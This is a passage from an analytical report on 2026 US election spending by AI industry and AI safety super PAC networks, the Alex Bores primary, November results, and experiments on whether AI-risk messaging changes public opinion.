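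Public First Action and its super PACs are on the other side of this contest. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC mostly passes money to the other two. One of the first candidates Public First Action backed was Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026).

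The two networks are closer on policy than their spending against each other suggests. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, denied that the group opposes state laws as such. Brad Carson, the head of Public First Action, accepted that preemption would be natural if Congress first passed comprehensive rules. They disagree mainly about how strict federal rules must be before states give up theirs.

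### Announced and recorded sums

Both networks have announced far more money than election filings show. Leading the Future, for example, told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but the super PAC and its affiliates reported $50.8 million in their filings for that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Some of the difference may be money that donors had promised but not yet paid, and some may have gone to Build American AI, whose income does not appear in those filings.

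| Network | Announced as raised | Shown in election filings |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million by the end of 2025; more than $140 million by April 2026 | $50.8 million raised by the end of 2025; $75.8 million by July 2026 |
| Public First Action | More than $80 million by the end of June 2026 | $24.3 million passed to its three super PACs by early November 2026 |

The $125 million that Koltai reports Leading the Future received from its main backers probably includes money that never reached the super PAC's account. Koltai also reports about $52 million in payments by the super PAC, which would leave more than $70 million. But *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group ended the campaign with just over $20 million. That balance is roughly consistent with the committees having received the $75.8 million that Citation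 Needed found in filings in July.

Public First Action said $20 million of its total had come in the last ten days of June and attributed the surge to a backlash against industry spending. According to its super PACs' filings, it gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC.

Groups worried about AI risk raised less than their opponents but did not spend less on the primaries, though people who share that worry often describe themselves as outspent. By late June, "pro-safety" committees had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and "pro-innovation" committees $22 million, according to Transformer's figures in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Over the whole election cycle, AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports.

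Spending records may not show who made the ads or what the airtime cost. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, had sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million, to two Delaware corporations (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). Both corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. The complaint alleges that the super PACs used them to hide which companies produced the ads.

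### Is Public First a safety advocate?

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy, and cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Reuters reported that the money would support candidates, but Transformer later found that this was wrong.

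On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift to Public First Action. The company said both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence federal, state or local elections. If the group's own fundraising total was accurate and it raised nothing else in July, Anthropic had by then supplied about two-fifths of its money.

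The restriction matters less than it seems. A group with $20 million for educating the public can keep more of its other donations for elections. People at Anthropic can also give as individuals. Public First PAC can spend Dario Amodei's $1 million on campaigns for or against politicians, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Axios reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the PAC more than $2 million.

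Critics see the contest as a business rivalry. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told NPR that it "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed SB 1047, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future might never have existed without Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

A commercial motive would not make the policies bad. Public First Action opposes preemption without federal safeguards, as the Alliance for Secure AI and FLI do, and some of its money comes from people who work for Anthropic's competitors, so it is reasonable to call it an advocate for AI safety rules. But those rules would leave Anthropic free to build ever more capable models, while FLI, MIRI and ControlAI want governments to stop it from building superintelligence. If Public First Action ever had to choose between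 a safety measure and Anthropic's survival as a frontier developer, Anthropic, its largest known donor, would obviously prefer to survive. The group has not yet publicly faced such a choice.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

The two networks fought directly over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that requires the largest developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul had lawmakers weaken its penalties and reporting rules, which brought it closer to California's SB 53. CNBC reports that Leading the Future then supported the law but still opposed Bores because he had pushed for the stronger version.

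Bores became the super PAC's first target. Yet one of Think Big's best-known ads against him attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software federal immigration agents use. Bores left in 2019 and has said he quit over that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to Leading the Future. The attack made sense only as a way to reach Democratic voters in Manhattan, who were far more likely to be angry about immigration raids than about requiring developers to report incidents.

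Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending in his favour differ. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million from the two networks together, which would make Public First's part about $13 million. Rogelberg gives $19 million from all pro-safety super PACs. By each estimate, Bores's supporters in the AI world outspent his opponents there by well over 50%.

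He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attack ads had helped Bores. He said that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin added that the super PAC had not celebrated Bores' defeat, which he took as a sign that it knew it had not caused the loss.

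Calvin's theory is plausible, since few state legislators get national news coverage, and Bores got it by being the industry's chief enemy. But Calvin is an ally, and a backlash is only one possible cause. Over the same months, Bores had more than $13 million in supportive advertising and a campaign of his own. Leading the Future could just as easily argue that he would have won without its ads, and one election isn't enough to tell which of them is right.

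Neither network got what it paid for. Public First failed to get Bores, its preferred candidate, into Congress. Leading the Future kept him out, but the man who beat him had supported the same law as Bores.

### Ads that leave out AI

Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many of the ads did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded both a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior".

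Public First Action's super PACs used the same method. In Texas, Defending Our Values ran an ad for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, and Jobs and Democracy ran one for the Democrat Colin Allred. The ads took opposite positions on Trump, and neither mentioned AI.

NBC News had already found no mention of AI in the networks' ads for the year's first primaries, in Texas and North Carolina. By April, at least seven Texas candidates had received more than $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs. The Texas Tribune (2026) also reported that the ads did not mention AI, and that the committees' names did not reveal their connection to it. ArcaMax quoted an ad for Oregon congresswoman Val Hoyle that praised her for standing up to "big pharma" and fighting for local jobs.

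Super PACs have a good tactical reason to leave AI out of their ads. They talk about whatever wins votes in a district, and AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in a survey by Blue Rose Research, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Leading the Future had a further reason to avoid the subject, because 57% of voters in a March NBC News poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

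Not mentioning AI has a drawback for Public First, though, because voters who saw the Allred ad learned nothing about AI and had no reason to worry about it more or less than before. If the ad helped AI safety at all, it did so by helping to elect a sympathetic politician or by making that politician grateful.

The candidates themselves were more outspoken. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns ran paid ads calling for technology companies to be held to account. It cites estimates that these campaigns spent a total of $60 million on such ads, and says that Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep criticizing them, so it had reason to define the category broadly. But a broad definition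 alone can't explain an increase from two ads to ads in 136 races.

The most common themes in these ads were the cost of living, data centres and corruption in Washington. Few were about the dangers of advanced AI. Some candidates did warn about AI's dangers or promise to protect children, and others attacked their opponents for taking the industry's help. In North Carolina's 1st District, one ad criticised the Republican Laurie Buckhout for receiving support from an AI super PAC.

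### The November results

After the Bores race, the two networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres and AI systems that might take their jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

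Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and the industry's super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The table lists the closer races involving the two main networks for which *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives both the amount spent and the result.

| Race | Money from the two networks | Result |
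|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
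| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

The range for South Carolina runs from White's count to Stan's higher one. The industry spent more there than on any other competitive race in the general election, and Andrews used that spending against Graham by calling her "Data Center Darline".

Two smaller ad buyers that favour stricter rules also did well. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded with backing from technology workers, had about $400,000 at the end of June but had spent $612,000 against Buckhout by November. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back, which works mainly on AI regulation and spent $977,000 on Rutinel in his primary.

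Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. It spent just over $1 million in Michigan and $810,000 in Maine. The group is hard to place in either camp, because in Kansas it bought an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

These results look better for advocates of regulation than for the industry, but a good night for Democrats could also explain them. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Public First's only success with general-election money in the table came from opposing a Republican, and Marques lost despite its help in his primary. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day, which is strong evidence of hostility to the buildings but little evidence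 of whom voters want to write rules for frontier models.

### Why win rates say little about ads

In early July, CNBC counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed. Two were still waiting for their elections, and Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

A super PAC can get a record like that without changing any votes. If it supports 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning anyway, it should expect 19 victories. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

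Fairshake's results show how much backing favourites can inflate a win rate. Its spokesman claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses a slightly different count and splits the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. Nobody has published the same breakdown for Leading the Future or Public First, though both also spent heavily on favourites.

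A loss can also be misleading, because it doesn't show that the ads failed. Groups tend to spend most where they expect a close race or see their candidate in trouble, so heavy spending and defeat often go together even when the ads help. Graham might have lost by more without the $4 million. To measure the effect of its ads, an advertiser needs to know how many votes the candidate would have won without them, and the election result doesn't show that.

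The networks may care more about influencing other politicians than voters. Kovacevich thinks much of the spending is meant to show politicians that they should expect attack ads from Leading the Future if they regulate AI without consulting the industry, and can count on help from Public First if they champion safety rules. Fairshake is an encouraging precedent for both networks, because Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency, after Fairshake spent heavily in 2024. On that view, the $8 million spent against Bores was worthwhile if it scared legislators elsewhere, whether or not it made him lose the race.

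Early signs suggest it did not scare many. Lasher promised to pursue the same agenda as Bores. In Utah, the White House had pressed the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill. He denounced AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state Senate and won. He told Axios that he would keep his focus on the same issues in the new chamber.

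## Whether the messages change opinion

Unlike an election result, a randomised experiment can show how a message changes the opinions of the people who see it. Researchers have published only a few experiments on warnings about AI. In the largest, people who read headlines about extinction became slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. None of the researchers below reports whether an effect lasted, and no AI safety group appears to have published a controlled test of an ad it ran.

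### Tests of the messages, newest first

The research firm Engagious held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script gave the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Details of the attack on Hugging Face came out before the second round, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified.

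This suggests that a real incident persuades better than a famous name. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure, comparison group or number of participants. Its other main finding was that people in the first round supported policies such as government testing and a "kill switch" whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A group that wants such a law may therefore not need to convince anyone about extinction.

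In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. They asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

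This is the closest thing to an advertiser's published test of its own message, but it tested an hour of argument, while people see a billboard for only a few seconds. The study had no comparison audience, and the people who came had chosen to hear about a book with that title. Their median starting estimate was 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that listeners may have felt social pressure to give a higher answer after the talk.

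Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared themes available to advertisers in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four short messages, drawn at random from a pool of 18, and asked for the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

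This method ranks messages against each other but can't measure whether they persuade, because it had no control group. The highest-ranked message might only please people who already agreed with it, and even the lowest-ranked might change minds. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad line could lower the whole theme's ranking, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Focus group participants cared about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility. An ad about work, such as FLI's "Hands", could therefore be popular without prompting anyone to contact a legislator.

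Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a smaller pilot with 100 Americans. He recruited 20 from his friends and family and the other 80 online, for $125.71. Each person read one of four short texts and said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. Of the 25 who read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned. Across all four texts, 79% reported at least some increase.

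Self-reports like these can show that readers took the text as a warning and that some felt it had moved them, which is enough to reject a text that bores or annoys people. They can't show how far opinion moved, because Wilson asked people to judge their own change afterwards and didn't record their views beforehand. Someone who was already worried may answer "more concerned" simply to agree with the text, and a friend may do so to be kind. Without a comparison group that read something unrelated, those answers can't be subtracted. The 52% figure also represents only 13 of 25 people, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way.

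Wilson nevertheless concludes that public opinion is "highly tractable" and cites an effect size of 0.228. That number measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading them changed people's opinions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments run from February to June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about extinction, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. People who read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe higher than those who read no headlines, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment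 and 0.25 points in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so the headlines probably caused the difference. But a slightly higher rating in a survey is weak evidence that anyone would vote differently. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about signing a petition and support for AI policies, though their article focuses on how people rated the risks.

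In the only randomised test of a jobs message, run in March 2024, Menon and Zhang told three groups that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People given an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. This gives some support to the MIRI judge who wanted to keep the word "close" out of the book's ads. There is no known comparable experiment on child safety, although children are central to FLI's television campaign.

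### How a campaign could measure its effect

An advertiser could run the same kind of experiment with real ads by choosing half of a set of areas at random, showing the ads only there and then surveying people in both halves. The random choice is essential to separate the ads' effect from existing opinion. FLI picked its five states partly because their residents already supported regulation, so comparing them with the rest of the country would not show how much of the difference the ads caused.

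The survey would have to be large. Suppose 50% of people in the areas without ads favour a policy, and the advertiser wants to detect a rise to 52%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance, or power, of finding one that does. These two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support:

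Respondents per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

If p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.52, each group needs 7.84 × 0.4996 ÷ 0.0004, or about 9,800 people, for a total of 19,600. Detecting a one-point shift would require four times as many. A poll of about 1,000 people, the size FLI usually commissions, could reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more between two equal groups.

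Even 9,800 respondents per group is too few if the advertiser randomises whole areas, because neighbours tend to have similar opinions, so each extra interview in the same area adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of respondents per area and r measures how similar opinions are within an area. With 100 respondents per area and an r of 0.01, the required sample doubles to about 19,500 per group. That means 195 areas with ads and 195 without, but the United States has only about 210 television markets. The advertiser would need smaller areas, which are easier to target with online ads or billboards than with broadcast television.

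A two-point shift across an area also requires a large effect on the people who see the ad, because many residents never do. If a quarter of residents see it, it has to move those viewers by eight points. Surveying the same people before and after would help detect smaller shifts, since their earlier answers explain much of the variation in their later ones. A third survey a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

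A cheaper option is to show the finished ad to a random half of an online survey panel. This would measure how much the ad persuades people who pay attention to it, but not how many people would notice it in real life. Even this would be better evidence than FLI has published for its campaign, which has a budget of up to $8 million.

### David Sacks and "propaganda money"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI czar, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a few donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk. As evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked,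 Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

Sacks is right that Americans are pessimistic about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research site Our World in Data. He excluded polls that anyone can sign up to answer, and found more negative than positive views of AI in all five. In an AP-NORC poll from late September 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

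But the timing doesn't fit his explanation. The table shows the trend from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* alongside the main US AI safety advertising each year.

| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Main AI safety advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | None known |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | None known |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | A few billboards |
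| 2024 | 51% | 11% | Ads for SB 1047 |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | Sponsored videos, MIRI's book ads, the Alliance for Secure AI's television ads |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | FLI's television films, election ads |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the best-documented advertiser had about $2,000 in its account. Concern then stayed level while spending on ads grew into the millions. Another survey series also conflicts with Sacks's theory. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before rising to 39% in 2026.

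News coverage of FLI's pause letter and the CAIS statement, both published in 2023, may well have added to the jump, and Sacks could reply that the money also supported public letters and research. But ChatGPT had been released only in November 2022, and people could react to it without reading a letter. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both letters, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until reports of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

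The 2026 rise in Gallup's series is harder to separate from advertising, because Gallup surveyed people in May, three months after FLI's television campaign began. Job fears look like a better explanation than the ads. The rise was largest among adults under 30, and the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 62% to 75% in a year. FLI had also announced ads for only five states.

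The budgets are small for such a large effect. FLI's $8 million ceiling works out at about three cents per American adult. If it costs $100 to persuade one person, roughly the cost in traditional political campaigning, $8 million would persuade 80,000 people, or 0.03% of adults. The $1 billion is much larger, but it covers years of grants for many purposes, including technical research. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article on who is producing anxiety about AI, contrasts FLI's $8 million with the more than $140 million behind Build American AI's side. That comparison is lopsided because it sets one campaign against a whole political network and leaves out Public First Action's $80 million. But neither network's election ads contained much about AI, and AI companies were meanwhile running many cheerful commercials for their products.

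Huxiu offers evidence that some of the alarm about AI is paid for. The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that she had refused a lobbying firm's offer of a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The firm would not name its client, and it had already scripted which papers she would cite and how frightened she should look. Huxiu also found that People First, a public relations firm working on "Protect What's Human", was recruiting builders, teachers, parents and veterans as creators. Both examples show attempts to influence opinion and are good reasons to demand disclosure, but neither shows that the attempts worked.

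The comparison with China is also weak evidence, because the two countries differ in their media, politics and recent experience of economic growth. Pessimism about AI is also not limited to the United States, so anyone who attributes it to American donors would have to explain why many Europeans share it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which only 31% of people were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more nervousness in Europe and North America and more excitement in Asia and Latin America.

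Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". Seismic's five-country survey supports him: 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about jobs, while extinction ranked last among the public's concerns, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If warnings of extinction had created the pessimism, extinction should rank higher. This argument is weaker for FLI, whose films are about those everyday worries, though people had them before the films came out.

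Extinction can still alarm people when a pollster raises it directly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. But the question was only about a potential threat, and respondents didn't have to say whether extinction or losing their job worried them more. Someone can be sincerely concerned about both and still rank extinction last.

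Sacks repeated his case that month, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks as saying "I think this is becoming a panic". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. But the public was already worried. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, almost the same as the 64% AP-NORC found after the resignation. The two polls offered different answer options, so comparing them could miss a small change, but a sudden panic should have shown up.

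The attack on Hugging Face and the wave of AI-assisted hacking that autumn also came too late to explain a majority that dates from 2023. They may have intensified existing worries or made them more specific, as the Engagious groups suggest. Data centres have given people another, more local reason to dislike the industry, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that a majority opposes building more. Work remains the most consistent theme. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make protecting workers a high priority, about as many as want it to keep AI under human control.

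Sacks has his own stake in the dispute, as he recently launched an AI super PAC. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promote the claim that the movement was bought because they want AI left unregulated. He concedes that AI safety groups are numerous and well funded, and that they deserve scepticism like any other interest group.

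### Do warnings of extinction advertise AI?

Other critics say the same warnings help the AI industry. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking enormous investments need to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Coxon had written in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio answers that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it.

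Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a good example for his side. According to Huxiu, the company announced that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and, on the same page, listed what a dozen chosen organisations would pay to use its model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates are not raising the alarm to help the labs. He also warned that many people in the movement could be too cosy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them. His reply deals with motives, which Serazio had already set aside. A better answer is that the effect depends on what the advertiser asks for. An executive who warns of extinction while selling access gives investors a reason to buy. ControlAI and MIRI use the same warning to demand a ban on the most valuable product those investors hope to own, so the investors would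 lose if the campaigns succeeded.

The warnings also seem to be poor advertising to the general public. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and Gallup found that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Investors may well react differently and take "dangerous" to mean "powerful".

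Hoes and Gilardi tested a related complaint, that talk of extinction helps companies by distracting people from the harm AI already does, and found no consistent evidence for it. In most comparisons, people who read about extinction stayed at least as worried about bias, misinformation and job losses, and participants rated those harms as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. Nobody has tested Serazio's argument in the same way, by asking people who had just read an extinction warning whether they were more willing to use an AI company's products or buy its shares.
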